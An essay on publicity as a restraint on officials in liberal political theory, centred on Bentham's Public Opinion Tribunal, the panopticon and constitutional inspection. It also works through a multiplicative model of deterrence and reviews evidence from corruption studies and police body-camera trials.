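# Publicity and transparency as checks on officials in liberal theory

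## What publicity is and how it could restrain officials

In political philosophy, publicity means that the public can know and judge an official act, rule or reason. A parliament practises it by printing its debates, and a court by hearing cases with its doors open. Liberal thinkers, who hold that power should be limited and justified to the people subject to it, have valued publicity since the late eighteenth century. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English founder of utilitarianism, gave it particular importance, mainly because he thought officials would abuse their power less if the public could see what they did and why.

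A Swedish law of 1766 obliged courts and officials to release most of their records for publication, according to *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017). In 1781 the French finance minister Jacques Necker published his country's budget for the first time, and Louis XVI dismissed him within months. In 1913 the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, who later sat on the Supreme Court, repeated the saying that sunlight is the best of disinfectants, though his targets were bankers, not officials. The US Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request the records of federal agencies, in 1966 and strengthened it in 1974 after the Watergate scandal. By 2022, 119 countries had adopted freedom-of-information rules, according to a count cited in *Transparency and corruption* (Mungiu-Pippidi, 2022).

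### Publicity and its neighbours

Most people today would call all of this "transparency," but Bruno dates the word's arrival in ordinary political talk to around 1990. He searched the archives of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and found no story on Watergate from 1972 to 1974 that used it. He thinks the word brought with it the bad assumption that disclosure prevents misrule more or less automatically.

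Naurin (2017), in *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU*, distinguishes transparency from publicity. Transparency means that information is available to anyone willing and able to look for it, while publicity means that the information has spread and people have taken it in. This is a stricter sense of "publicity" than the older one, under which an act is public once people are in a position to know and judge it, but the difference he describes is real whichever definition one uses. The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member states pass EU laws, illustrates it well. It has released thousands of documents and regularly broadcasts its legislative deliberations live, yet in 2008 the political scientist Simon Hix called it probably the most secretive legislature in the world, in a comparison that included China's National People's Congress. Naurin's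 explanation is that the Council discloses plenty about process (agendas, minutes, who took which position) but very little about the substance of its decisions and the reasons for them. In a national parliament, the majority has to defend itself against the minority in open debate, which turns technical detail into something newspapers can report. Council ministers instead reach agreement in committee.

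Accountability is distinct from publicity. In *Transparency and Corruption*, Lindstedt and Naurin (2005) count an official as accountable only if misconduct brings some kind of sanction. A minister whom everyone knows to be corrupt but nobody can sanction acts in full publicity without being accountable.

Publicity is distinct from free speech but of little use without it. A state could open every file and jail anyone who commented on the contents. It could also let people speak freely but keep the files secret, which would leave its critics guessing. Tyler reports in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* that Bentham would have forbidden governments to ban or tax political discussion and legally required officials to produce the information that discussion needed.

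The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that publicity has two opposites, secrecy and privacy, and that it is easy to slide from attacking one to attacking the other. Exposing officials does not require exposing everybody. Bentham, as Tyler shows, would have barred officials from asking about citizens' religious beliefs, and would have let judges hear evidence on intimate family matters behind closed doors, so long as they kept a record that others could check later. Similarly, a tax inspector's reasons for opening an audit should be open to the public, but this does not extend to the taxpayer's medical deductions. The hard cases are those in which one record covers both, as when video from a police officer's body camera shows the officer's behavior and the inside of somebody's bedroom.

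### Actual and hypothetical publicity

Actual publicity is disclosure to a real audience. Hypothetical publicity is a thought experiment about whether an act, or the principle behind it, could be disclosed and still succeed. The best-known version is the publicity test that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795.

A publicity test of principles leaves room for actual secrecy about acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose a tax authority picks returns for audit at random and keeps the list secret. Publishing the list in advance would defeat its purpose, because the people on it would put their books in order and everyone else would take less care. The authority could still disclose that it keeps such a list, and most taxpayers would probably approve. An authority that reasons in this way meets a standard of publicity without publishing the list.

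A thought experiment about publicity can guide an official who already wants to behave well, but it doesn't restrain one who doesn't, because nobody else learns anything from it. People who argue that publicity deters abuse must therefore mean actual publicity.

### The argument in five steps

The argument matters most for enforcers, meaning officials or systems that apply rules to people with coercive effect, such as police, tax or immigration officers. An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects breaches, decides on them or imposes consequences on behalf of a government.

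Reformers usually put the case for disclosure in a sentence. *Does Transparency Improve Governance* gives the standard version: information about government empowers citizens to hold officials responsible, which reduces corruption and mismanagement. That compresses a good deal, and *Seeing the State* makes the complaint that researchers have seldom tested the assumptions inside it. Spelled out, they are these:

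1. Somebody discloses what the official did.
2. Members of the public read the disclosure and understand it.
3. They judge the conduct wrong.
4. Their judgement costs the official something, such as a job, money, liberty or a good name.
5. Officials foresee all this and refrain.

The argument that publicity restrains officials fails if any step fails. People may not read the report, they may understand it and approve of what the official did, or they may be angry but have no way to punish the official. Even if all these steps work, publicity will not restrain an official who did not expect them to.

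One can put this in symbols. The nearest published forerunner is a small model by Lindstedt and Naurin, in which an official takes a bribe if the perceived benefit is greater than the probability of being held accountable multiplied by the cost of being held accountable. The five steps break that single probability into four. Let an officer stand to gain G from an unlawful search. Let r be the probability that the search comes to light; c the probability that, once it has, people read about it and understand; j the probability that, having understood, they condemn it; and s the probability that their condemnation brings a penalty. Let L be the size of the penalty, in the same units as G. The officer refrains if

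r · c · j · s · L > G

Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so their product is the chance that the whole chain holds, even if the steps are not independent.

Suppose an officer is tempted to search a flat without a warrant. The arrest that might follow is worth 1,000 to him in promotion prospects, and the penalty, if it were ever imposed, would be 10,000. Say r is 0.6, c is 0.5, j is 0.7 and s is 0.4. Each probability is at least 0.4, but their product is only 0.084. The expected penalty is therefore 840, which is less than the 1,000 he could gain, so he searches the flat.

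Suppose the police force then adopts cameras and publishes every search, so that r rises to 1. The expected penalty becomes 1,400, which keeps this officer outside but not a colleague with 1,500 to gain. Further disclosure cannot deter the colleague, because r cannot exceed 1, so the other three factors and the penalty limit what disclosure alone can do. If the force had left r at 0.6 and doubled the chance that condemnation leads to a penalty, from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected penalty would have been 1,680, enough to stop both. Because the factors are multiplied, the same proportional improvement in any of them has the same effect. The weakest factor therefore usually has the most room for improvement, but campaigners for open government tend to work on r.

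The shrinkage is quick. With all four probabilities equal, and the same made-up gain of 1,000:

| Each of r, c, j and s | Chance that the whole chain holds | Penalty needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.656 | about 1,500 |
| 0.7 | 0.240 | about 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 16,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | about 123,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 million |

Foresight, the last of the five steps, has no letter of its own because it governs all the others. Deterrence depends on the officer's own estimates of those numbers, even when they are wrong. Stricter discipline deters nobody if officers have not heard about it, and a camera that records nothing can deter them for a while if they believe it works.

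This is a crude picture of a person. Many officers refrain from searching flats unlawfully because they think it wrong, and the inequality has no bearing on them. It also treats the penalty as something that follows condemnation, but Lindstedt and Naurin observe that for some people the embarrassment of exposure is sanction enough. For an officer like that, s is close to 1, and whether publicity restrains him depends on how much L he feels.

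### Some evidence that the steps multiply

If the steps combine as a product, improving one should achieve little where the others are weak. Lindstedt and Naurin tested something close to this on corruption in 107 countries. They used press freedom to measure whether misconduct comes to light, years of schooling to measure whether people can take in the information, and free elections to measure whether they can punish officials. They chose press freedom over freedom-of-information laws because very few corrupt deals turn up in public archives, so journalists have to dig for them. The same presumably goes for unlawful searches, which an officer is unlikely to call unlawful in his own report.

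All measures ran from 0 to 10. In a country without electoral democracy, each extra point of press freedom was associated with 0.15 points more corruption, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each point of electoral democracy shifted that association by 0.08 points toward less corruption, so at the top of the democracy scale a point of press freedom was associated with about 0.65 points less corruption. The two researchers could be reasonably confident of a reduction only where the democracy score was above 6. Schooling changed the association in a similar way and seemed to matter more than democracy, since in a model that included both, press freedom had no detectable effect at very low levels of schooling, however free the elections were.

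In earlier research, Brunetti and Weder estimated that if Nigeria had Norway's press freedom, its corruption would fall to Belgium's level. Lindstedt and Naurin took Nigeria's weak elections into account and estimated a much smaller fall, to Albania's level. They were not confident that corruption would fall at all.

I would not lean on these figures too heavily.

The corruption scores record the perceptions of business people, residents and experts, and a comparison of countries at roughly one moment cannot show that a freer press caused the difference. More schooling also went, on balance, with more corruption, which Lindstedt and Naurin could not explain. Their data do not cover whether the public condemned what it learned or whether officials expected a penalty. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the effect of disclosure were a product of several conditions, and it counts against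 the belief that disclosure works by itself.

### Reasons for publicity besides deterrence

Publicity could be worth having even if it deterred no officials. Bentham noted that voters need to know what their representatives have done before they can choose sensibly between them, and that officials who work in the open receive suggestions and corrections they would otherwise miss.

Respect for the governed is a different kind of reason for publicity because it does not depend on results. Bruno derives duties of disclosure from representation, liberty and equality, and holds that these duties remain even though disclosure often fails to deliver what its advocates promise. If the police break down a woman's door, she has a claim to know under what rule they acted, whether or not telling her changes how they treat other people.

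Publicity may also improve the reasons on which officials act. John Stuart Mill, arguing in 1861 that electors should vote openly, saw value in making a person settle "before he acts, what he shall say if called to account". He insisted that this works even when the public is not qualified to judge well, because the discipline comes from preparing the defence. If he is right, an official's reasoning can improve even if nobody reads the disclosure, so long as the official thinks someone might. The political theorist Jon Elster describes a more cynical version, which he calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Speakers with an audience have to present self-interest as principle, and then find it awkward to abandon the principle later.

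The evidence on this is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Naurin's finding that industry lobbyists in the EU already appealed to the common good in private and, if anything, talked more about their own interests in public. It also cites Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's finding that the prospect of published minutes made expert advisers at central banks less willing to dissent. James Madison described a related problem in a conversation that the historian Jared Sparks recorded in 1830. He said that if members of the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787 had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to hold their ground, whereas behind closed doors they could change their minds.

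## Bentham's tribunal of public opinion

Bentham took it as an axiom that everyone, including officials, ultimately seeks their own pleasure and avoids their own pain. He thought government ought to aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number, but that officials are no more naturally inclined to pursue this than anyone else. He called an official's interest a "sinister interest" when it conflicts with the interest of the community.

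Bentham's phrase "sinister interest" usually describes an ordinary arrangement, though it sounds like an accusation of villainy. A judge who lives on fees gains from every additional hearing, and so do the lawyers who appear before him. All of them can sincerely believe that slow and expensive procedure protects litigants. Bentham called the partnership "Judge & Co." Schofield (2006), in *Utility and Democracy*, dates the idea of sinister interest to about 1804, when Bentham was writing on judicial procedure and evidence, and argues that it separates the nineteenth-century radical from the Enlightenment reformer he had been in the eighteenth. Bentham had once hoped that government would reform itself when somebody showed it how, but he came to think that rulers had good reasons, from their own point of view, not to listen. In *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 2*, he held that a government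 run for "the sinister interest of the ruling one and the sub-ruling few" needs corruption and delusion to keep going.

The usual remedy for misrule in Bentham's day was to divide power among several bodies so that each would check the others. Bentham thought this was mostly confused. King, Lords and Commons could each block a measure that hurt its own sinister interest, but nothing stopped all three from agreeing on one that hurt only the public. Schofield describes manuscripts of 1789 in which Bentham argued that such bodies, once they agreed, could do anything to the people, provided they kept their proceedings secret, suppressed public meetings, controlled the press and restricted communication. He even preferred a single ruler with the whole power of government, so long as that ruler could not stop people from telling him and each other what they thought.

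### A court that does not exist

Bentham worked out the claim most fully in *Securities against Misrule* (1822), which he wrote for Tripoli, a North African state under a hereditary pasha. The plan included a charter that the pasha might grant while keeping his throne. Since nobody could vote a pasha out, Bentham needed a check that did not depend on votes, which he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. He developed it further in his *Constitutional Code*, a model constitution for any nation with liberal opinions.

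Bentham admitted that the tribunal is a fiction. He spent much of his career attacking fictions in law and politics, including natural rights, but he kept this one because he thought it useful. As Tyler explains, the tribunal has no stable membership, internal structure or constitution. Anyone in the world who takes an interest in the conduct of officials belongs to it, whether male or female, citizen or foreigner. This is much wider than the electorate in the *Code*, which Bentham confined to men over 21 who could read. A woman in Leeds with no vote could judge a minister in London or Tripoli. People who attend a trial, listen to a debate, hold a political meeting or watch a play with a political subject are, in Bentham's terms, committees of the tribunal.

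Bentham also acknowledged that the tribunal can do little directly: "It is by publicity that the Public Opinion Tribunal does whatsoever it does." Without publicity, he added, it is like a workman without his tool and can do nothing.

### Its four functions

Bentham gave the tribunal four functions, and each looks different beside the work of a real court.

The tribunal gathers evidence, which Bentham called its statistic or evidence-furnishing function. People notice what officials do, write it down and pass it on. A court can summon witnesses, put them on oath and punish them for lying, while members of the public can only ask. Bentham partly compensated for this by giving officials a legal duty to produce information. He also retained defamation law for accusations that were knowingly false or reckless, which partly fills the role of perjury law in court. Nothing in the scheme guarantees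 the accused official a hearing, though he can reply in the newspapers.

The censorial function, or censure, is the equivalent of a verdict. A court tries a definite charge under an existing rule, reaches one decision and closes the case. Each member of the public reaches a separate decision, without a formal charge, and the public can reopen the matter at any time. This looseness has an advantage, because people can condemn conduct that breaks no law, such as a minister giving every post he controls to a cousin.

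The tribunal also has a drawback that should have troubled Bentham more than it did. Tyler compares its judgements to the common law, which English judges built up case by case, since uncoordinated decisions gradually become something like rules for officials. But Bentham hated the common law because, as Schofield explains, people could not know what it required until a judge had ruled against them. Officials have much the same problem with public opinion.

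The tribunal's executive function corresponds to carrying out a court's sentence. A court fixes a penalty and has bailiffs and jailers to impose it, but in Bentham's scheme each person decides separately whether to think less of the official, refuse him small favours, vote against him or, in the last resort, stop obeying him. His punishment is the sum of these decisions. Because no one sets it in advance, it may be out of proportion to the offence, so that he suffers little for a grave abuse or is ruined by a clumsy remark.

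Lastly, the public suggests improvements, a role Bentham called the melioration-suggestive function. For example, someone who has queued all day at a customs house may well know how to shorten the queue. In this role the tribunal does more than a court, which mostly settles the dispute before it.

### Newspapers and the two sections

The public is scattered and needs some way to attend to the same thing at the same time, and Bentham assigned that role to newspapers. A pamphlet on misrule appears once and reaches people who already care about the subject. A newspaper comes out daily, so it can return to the same official until he answers, and it also reaches people who bought it for other news, such as shipping. The editor does roughly what the clerk and the presiding judge do in a court, because he receives complaints, decides which deserve attention and puts them before the public.

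Editors can print lies or be bought. Bentham addressed the dangers of a free press in *On the Liberty of the Press, and Public Discussion*, a set of letters to the Spanish people from 1820. He conceded that all liberty carries some danger, but argued that all power does too, and asked readers to compare the danger of power with this check to the danger of power without it. He worried more about governments making newspapers too expensive for people to buy. In Britain at the time, a stamp duty of fourpence a copy raised the price of a newspaper to about sevenpence, more than most labourers could spend on one.

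Bentham also saw that members of the public disagreed, and in his constitutional writings of the 1820s he divided the tribunal into a democratic section and an aristocratic section. The democratic section consists of the many, who have no share in the profits of misrule. Because he held that the interest of the community is the sum of its members' interests, he expected their judgement to come close to the general interest. The aristocratic section consists of the rich and influential, who share in the profits of misrule or hope to, and who are lenient towards abuses that benefit them. They are far fewer, but they have more leisure to follow public affairs and more influence over what others think.

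An official cares most about the good opinion of his colleagues, his relations and the people he dines with. In Bentham's time most of these people belonged to the aristocratic section of the tribunal, so the threat of losing the esteem of the many might hardly deter him.

### The case in *Political Tactics*

Bentham wrote his most systematic defence of publicity around the start of the French Revolution, before the tribunal had its name. It is a chapter of *Political Tactics*, his treatise on how assemblies should conduct business. Schofield notes that the English manuscripts disappeared in the 1810s. The English text in circulation was translated back from the French version that his editor, Étienne Dumont, produced, so we should not put much weight on its exact wording.

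The chapter gives six reasons for an assembly to work in public:

1. It constrains members to do their duty. They face many temptations, and the watchfulness of the public is the most constant reason to resist them.
2. It secures the people's confidence, since a good plan prepared in secret alarms them more than a bad one prepared in the open.
3. Governors learn what the governed want.
4. Electors can choose from knowledge.
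5. The assembly can profit from what outsiders know.
6. It is entertaining.

Bentham apologised for his last reason, the amusement publicity provides, as less serious than the rest, but it supports his argument more than he seems to have realised. If people follow their own interests, they have little reason to spend an evening reading about customs officers, because one reader's attention changes almost nothing and everybody benefits from better officials whether or not they read. People who enjoy a political scandal will still read about it without any sense of duty, and newspapers will print it because it sells. However, people who read for amusement will choose whatever is amusing, so more of them will judge a minister's affair than an unlawful method of calculating tax.

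Bentham then answered the objection that the public was too ignorant and passionate to judge an assembly. He granted that not one person in a hundred could form an enlightened opinion on the questions before the assembly. But he argued that the public judges anyway, and secrecy only removes the means of judging well. He divided people into those who pay no attention to public affairs, those who borrow their opinions from others, and those who judge for themselves. Publicity cannot harm people who ignore it. People who judge for themselves will judge better with the documents in front of them, and those who borrow opinions will then borrow better ones.

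This is a good answer to the complaint about ignorance, but it depends heavily on the few who judge for themselves. If they have a sinister interest, or if someone has deceived them, their mistake spreads to everyone who copies them. Bentham's account of the aristocratic section gives reason to expect this.

Some objected that publicity exposes members of an assembly to undeserved hatred. Bentham replied that a politician who cannot endure a temporary injustice is unfit for the job, and that errors fade while truth lasts. This would not comfort a member whose house a mob burned down before the public recognized its mistake. He was more persuasive on the danger from kings. Some argued that an assembly in a monarchy needed secrecy to protect it from royal anger. Bentham pointed out that the king would always find out what had happened, so secrecy would only keep the facts from the people, who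 were the assembly's sole protectors.

Bentham allowed three exceptions to publicity. An assembly should suspend it where it would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people, or punish the guilty too severely. He thought the rule could not be absolute, since nobody can foresee every emergency, but he opposed making secrecy the normal practice of government, because "secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy".

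Two of the three exceptions concern harm to individuals rather than reasons of state. Bentham also took that harm into account in his designs for the Sotimion, a residence where unmarried pregnant women could live out of sight. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, an article first published in *Political Theory*, finds that these designs show he valued concealment as protection against the harm of exposure. The exception for excessive punishment also implies a weakness in the tribunal, since a court can fit the penalty to the offence but nobody can limit how the public punishes an offence it knows about.

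### Why fear a court with no bailiffs?

Bentham's tribunal covers the disclosure, understanding and judgement steps of the five-step argument quite well. The fourth step, in which judgement has bad consequences for the official, is more difficult, though Bentham offered several ways this could happen.

The plainest sanction is dismissal. Under the *Constitutional Code*, voters elect the legislature every year, can recall their representative at any time and can remove ministers and judges. Members of the tribunal who have votes can therefore help remove an official they think badly of. But then the punishment comes from the vote, and publicity helps voters decide whom to punish. This is a good theory, and it fits Lindstedt and Naurin's finding that a freer press went with less corruption only where elections were reasonably free. It gives no reason to expect much from publicity in Tripoli,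 where the ruler was not elected.

Where there are no elections, people can still check a ruler by refusing to obey. Bentham wrote in 1816 that power is made out of the submission of the people under it, so even a despot loses power if enough of them stop paying and obeying. This check is weak because it requires people to act together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governor extorts 5 coins a year from each of 10,000 merchants. A merchant who refuses alone will lose 50 in reprisals, so he pays. If 2,000 refuse together, the governor cannot punish them all, reprisals cost each of them perhaps 2, and refusing is the better choice. All the merchants may hate the governor and still pay, because none of them knows what the others will do.

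Bentham had noticed the problem in *A Fragment on Government* (1776), where he asked by what common signal people could know that the moment for resistance had come, and answered that there was none. Publicity comes closest to supplying one. A merchant who reads about the extortion in a newspaper already knew about it, but he learns that the other merchants have read about it too. This is a better argument for publicity under a despot than any based on the governor's feelings, and it explains why despots ban newspapers that print only what everyone knows. But it works only for abuses that many people suffer at once and resent, so an officer who beats one prisoner does not risk a general refusal to pay taxes.

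That leaves esteem, which matters a good deal to some officials. But how much they suffer from losing it depends on whether they have a good name to lose and on whose esteem they value, which leads back to the aristocratic section of the tribunal.

Bentham wrote that tyranny "would be banished from the earth, could it but once be sufficiently known". Tyler doubts this for a more basic reason than weak penalties. Bentham thought that people who reasoned properly would reach the same conclusions, but Tyler thinks he never found a way to free the public from assumptions their rulers had an interest in spreading. A public that held such assumptions might know about an abuse and approve of it.

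### Trust that officials have to earn

In *Political Tactics*, Bentham recommended publicity because it wins the people's confidence, yet when critics called it a system of distrust, he agreed and added that every good political institution rests on distrust. Bruno (2017), in *Vigilance and Confidence*, argues that confidence and distrust go together. He separates the standpoint of someone designing institutions from that of citizens overseeing them. On his reading, Bentham advised sober distrust of public authorities in general and trust in the particular officials and institutions that prove worthy of it.

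If Bruno is right, publicity affects an official's incentives in two ways, because it lets him gain a good name as well as lose one. Suppose two tax inspectors are each offered a bribe. One works for a service with a long public record of honesty, so exposure would cost her a reputation that took years to build. The other works for a service that everybody already thinks is corrupt, so exposure would only confirm what people say about him. The penalty L in the inequality from the first section is large for her and close to zero for him. Indiscriminate distrust is meant to deter misconduct, but it weakens the deterrent because it leaves officials with less reputation to lose.

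The main question is whether citizens can tell the two inspectors apart. They could if they saw complete records, including the thousands of routine cases that the honest inspector handled properly. But they mostly see news, and newspapers don't report that a tax inspector handled another case properly. A public that learns only of scandals will probably distrust all officials about equally, which is the outcome Bruno's Bentham wanted to avoid.

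### Juries and judges as the tribunal's institutions

Ben Dor (1997), in *Constitutional Limits and the Public Sphere*, gives the tribunal an even larger role, arguing that Bentham thought the public's collective judgement both set the limits on officials and helped to enforce them. On the ordinary view, a constitution sets the limits. In Ben Dor's account, officials make and apply rules, people judge what they do, and this continuing exchange determines how far coercion may go. This would explain how Bentham could refuse to write limits on the legislature into his constitution and still count as a theorist of limited government. It also means that the limits change with public opinion, so they give poor protection to anyone the public dislikes.

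In *The institutionalisation of public opinion*, Ben Dor argues that an exchange between officials and "amorphous public opinion" needs a place to happen, and he finds one in Bentham's plans for the courts. Bentham wanted to replace the ordinary jury with a "quasi-jury", a few members of the public who would sit with the judge, question witnesses and state their opinion of the case. The judge would keep the whole power of decision and the whole responsibility for it, but if he overruled them he would have to do so in public, with their contrary opinion on the record. Ben Dor argues that this would focus public scrutiny at little expense, and that judges, standing between officials and an organised part of the public, could then decide the limits of official power.

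The quasi-jury corrects several of the tribunal's defects. Its members hear both sides, consider a definite charge, have to pay attention because they are in the room, and need not rely on a newspaper's choice of cases. But three or four people are easier to intimidate or bribe than the whole reading public, which is presumably one reason Bentham also kept the proceedings open.

The quasi-jury also has no effect on an abuse until somebody brings a case. An immigration officer who wrongly turns a family away at a port may never hear of them again. They have no lawyer and go home on the next ship, and the only account of what happened at the desk is the one he wrote.

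## Bentham's plan to keep officials under inspection

Bentham did not want an officer to write the only account of what happened at his desk. His remedy, an idea that began with a prison, was to let other people see the officer at work and to have the officer write much more, in standard books that his superiors and the public could check.

### The prison and its keeper

In *Panopticon*, a set of letters he wrote from Russia in 1787, Bentham described a circular building that his brother Samuel had devised for keeping people under inspection. Cells line the circumference, and an inspector lives in a lodge at the centre. Daylight from the outer windows makes each prisoner visible from the lodge, while blinds and partitions stop the prisoners from telling whether anyone is inside it. In a building 100 feet across, one lodge could cover two floors, or 96 prisoners. Watching every prisoner all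 the time would be ideal but is impossible, so Bentham wanted each prisoner to believe at every moment that someone might be watching.

Bentham thought prisoners would see through a pretence of inspection. They would try slight offences, move on to worse ones if nothing happened, and soon learn to tell loose inspection from strict. So the inspector had to actually watch as much of the time as possible. Bentham expected the inspector's family to help without pay, because they would have little else to look at.

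The less familiar half of the design concerns the staff. In an ordinary prison, a prisoner mistreated by a warder has few chances to tell the governor. In the panopticon, the head keeper sees the warders as easily as the prisoners. Bentham offered this as an answer to the question *quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (who guards the guards?). By itself, the answer is incomplete because nobody watches the head keeper.

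Bentham relied on visitors to keep prison staff under inspection. Magistrates already inspected prisons, but they disliked the work, risked catching a fatal fever, and had to open the cells one at a time. At two minutes a cell, a visit to a prison of nine hundred cells would take thirty hours, giving the staff plenty of time to tidy the worst cells and threaten the people in them. From the central lodge of Bentham's panopticon, a magistrate would see everything at once. Bentham thought a quarter of an hour would be enough for the whole of Newgate, London's main prison.

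Bentham also wanted the doors open to anyone who cared to look in, and he did not mind whether they came to see a relative or out of curiosity. These visitors would assist the keeper if he did his job and be "witnesses and judges should he ever be unfaithful" to it. Bentham called them "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", thirty-five years before he worked out the tribunal of public opinion for Tripoli.

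Bentham backed up the visits with financial incentives meant to make it profitable for a selfish keeper to treat prisoners decently. Tusseau (2004), in *Sur le panoptisme de Jeremy Bentham*, describes how a private contractor would run the prison and live off the prisoners' work. The contractor would receive a premium for each life he preserved and pay a fine whenever a former prisoner offended again. He would also have to publish his accounts, his methods and, in effect, the whole history of his prison.

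However, the visitors were weaker judges than Bentham suggested. In a footnote, he allowed the prison to keep them behind a rail and, in some cases, to forbid all conversation with prisoners. A prisoner could speak to the lodge through a tin tube, but only those in the lodge would hear him. Bentham recommended gagging prisoners who shouted. A visitor could therefore see that a prisoner was thin or injured, but might have no way of asking why.

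### A complaint in a ministry

The *Constitutional Code* applies the same devices to government. Bentham wrote there that good government depends on architecture more than people had so far noticed. He planned thirteen ministries in a circle within reach of the prime minister, connected by speaking tubes. Inside each ministry, waiting rooms would surround the offices, so that members of the public could bring business to officials and examine the officials' work. Bentham considered putting up with this part of the job, saying that a soldier is paid to be shot at and a civil official is "paid for being spoken and written at".

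Officials would also have to keep books in a standard form. Tusseau lists four main ones:

- The service book records the work that officials do.
- The loss book records what has gone missing or been wasted, how much of it, and why.
- The outset book is an inventory of staff, buildings, movable goods and money.
- The journal records what comes in, what goes out and what moves about within the ministry.

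Bentham wanted officials to write their records using Ralph Wedgwood's method of producing several copies at once. The copies are cheap to distribute, and a clerk who wanted to change an entry later would have to find every one.

Bentham defined oppression as a wrong that an official does to a member of the public by using the power of his office. For example, a clerk at the ministry for the relief of the poor, one of the thirteen ministries, would be oppressing a widow if he offered to put her name on the list for two shillings. Tyler reports that Bentham thought publicity was the only remedy for oppression.

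The clerk makes his demand within sight, and perhaps hearing, of the people in the waiting room. This might stop him. If it doesn't, the widow can complain, and the ministry has to enter her complaint in an official register that Bentham called the Incidental Complaint-Book. The minister must inspect his department every year and pursue the complaints he finds. He can dismiss the clerk. If the minister protects the clerk instead, the complaint is still on record, and a newspaper can ask the minister about it. Voters who dislike his answer can remove him.

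The widow may wait nearly a year for the minister's inspection. The other books will not help her much either, because a clerk who pockets two shillings does not write it in the journal. They are more useful for detecting theft from the ministry, when stock or money recorded as received later turns out to be missing. To detect extortion, the minister has to rely mainly on repeated entries in the complaint book. One complaint might come from a liar, but if nine of a ministry's ten clerks each attract one complaint in a year and the tenth attracts fifteen, the minister has a good idea whom to question.

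This only works if people dare to complain. A clerk whom everyone fears will have a clean page, and so will an honest one.

### What Bentham turned round

It is tempting to call this the panopticon turned inside out, and in several respects it is.

| | Prisoner in the panopticon | Official under the *Constitutional Code* |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | An inspector, his household and visitors | Anyone who visits the office or reads its books |
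| Where the watchers are | At the centre, behind blinds | In rooms around the office, openly |
| When | Day and night | While he does the work of the office |
| Why | To make him work and keep the rules | To stop him abusing his power |
| Whether he can leave | No | Yes, by resigning |

Bentham's plan for officials shares two features with his prison. He starts by suspecting the person he wants watched, whether a convict or a minister, and he relies more on the expectation of punishment than on punishment itself. Tusseau quotes a passage in which Bentham hopes that the people will hardly ever have to dismiss or punish their agents, but that the agents will be as aware as possible that the people might do so.

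Letting the public watch officials does not reverse the balance of power between them. Unlike a prison inspector, who needs nothing from the prisoners, the widow in the waiting room needs the clerk to approve her claim, so she has good reason to overlook the two shillings. Bentham partly makes up for this by also admitting people who have no business with the clerk, but they have less reason to come.

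Bentham also extended inspection beyond the state, so it was not strictly limited to official life. Tyler quotes him as saying that no honest interest could be served by shielding any establishment from it, "howsoever private". A factory owner or a hospital governor could expect inspectors as well.

### Foucault's panopticon and Semple's

Most people who have heard of the panopticon know it from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that its main effect is to make the inmate permanently aware that he is visible, so that power works automatically. It hardly matters who is in the lodge, or whether anyone is, because the prisoner comes to police himself. Foucault regarded the panopticon as a technique of power that schools, factories, hospitals and armies could also use, and as a model of the society that relied on them. Others went further, including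 the historian Michelle Perrot, cited by Tusseau, who already saw the Gulag in it.

Bentham's letters partly support Foucault. Bentham advertised his building as "a new mode of obtaining power of mind over mind", and he offered it for schools and workhouses as readily as for prisons.

The historian Janet Semple is Bentham's best-known defender. According to Tusseau, she sees the panopticon as a tool a government might use and denies that it was Bentham's model for government itself. She also defends it by comparing it with the punishments and prisons it would have replaced. English law at the time punished about two hundred offences with death, and Bentham wanted to abolish the death penalty. Prisons kept people in irons, which he thought his design would make unnecessary. The keeper of an ordinary prison answered to almost nobody, whereas the panopticon's keeper would have had the public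 walking through his building.

Foucault knew about the visitors and granted that they would help to prevent tyranny, but Tusseau thinks he played them down. His book, the best-known on the panopticon, also garbles the phrase in which Bentham explains who was supposed to watch the keeper. Semple (1992), in *Foucault and Bentham*, points out that Foucault rendered it as "grand comité du tribunal du monde", which leaves out the word "open". His translator then turned this back into English as "the great tribunal committee of the world", which Semple calls nonsensical.

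Semple is right that Foucault's picture omits too much of the design to serve as an account of Bentham's politics. But Tusseau thinks the prison and the constitution are undeniably related, and the speaking tubes and circular buildings strongly support his view. The more sensible conclusion is that Bentham used one technique for two purposes. Even if it is sinister to make a prisoner police himself, it need not be sinister to make a policeman do so, because the policeman has power over other people and chose the job.

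Foucault and Bentham also agreed that people restrain themselves when they expect someone to see them. This is the last step of the five-step argument, and researchers have tested it on police officers.

### Cameras on police officers

A police body camera is a small video recorder that an officer wears on the chest or head. By 2016, almost half of American police agencies, and 80% of those with 500 or more officers, had adopted them, according to US Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited in *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025).

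Much of the early enthusiasm came from Rialto, a small city in California. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015), in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, reported a year-long trial there with 54 front-line officers. The researchers randomly chose which of 988 shifts officers would work with cameras. Officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them. Complaints against the police fell from 0.7 per thousand contacts with the public before the trial to 0.07 during it.

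These effects are large, but they rest on small numbers. If cameras made no difference, 25 incidents would still split at least as unevenly as 17 to 8 about one time in nine, on a rough calculation that treats incidents as independent and the two kinds of shift as equally common. Complaints were compared from one year to the next, so anything else that changed in Rialto could have contributed to their fall. The same officers also worked both with and without cameras, so any good habits they carried over to shifts without them would have made the cameras look less effective than they were.

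Washington DC ran a much larger trial. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) described how the city randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. The differences in use of force, complaints, and the other police activities and court outcomes they measured were very small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which may have hidden some of the effect, but it is hard to believe that it hid a halving of force like the one in Rialto.

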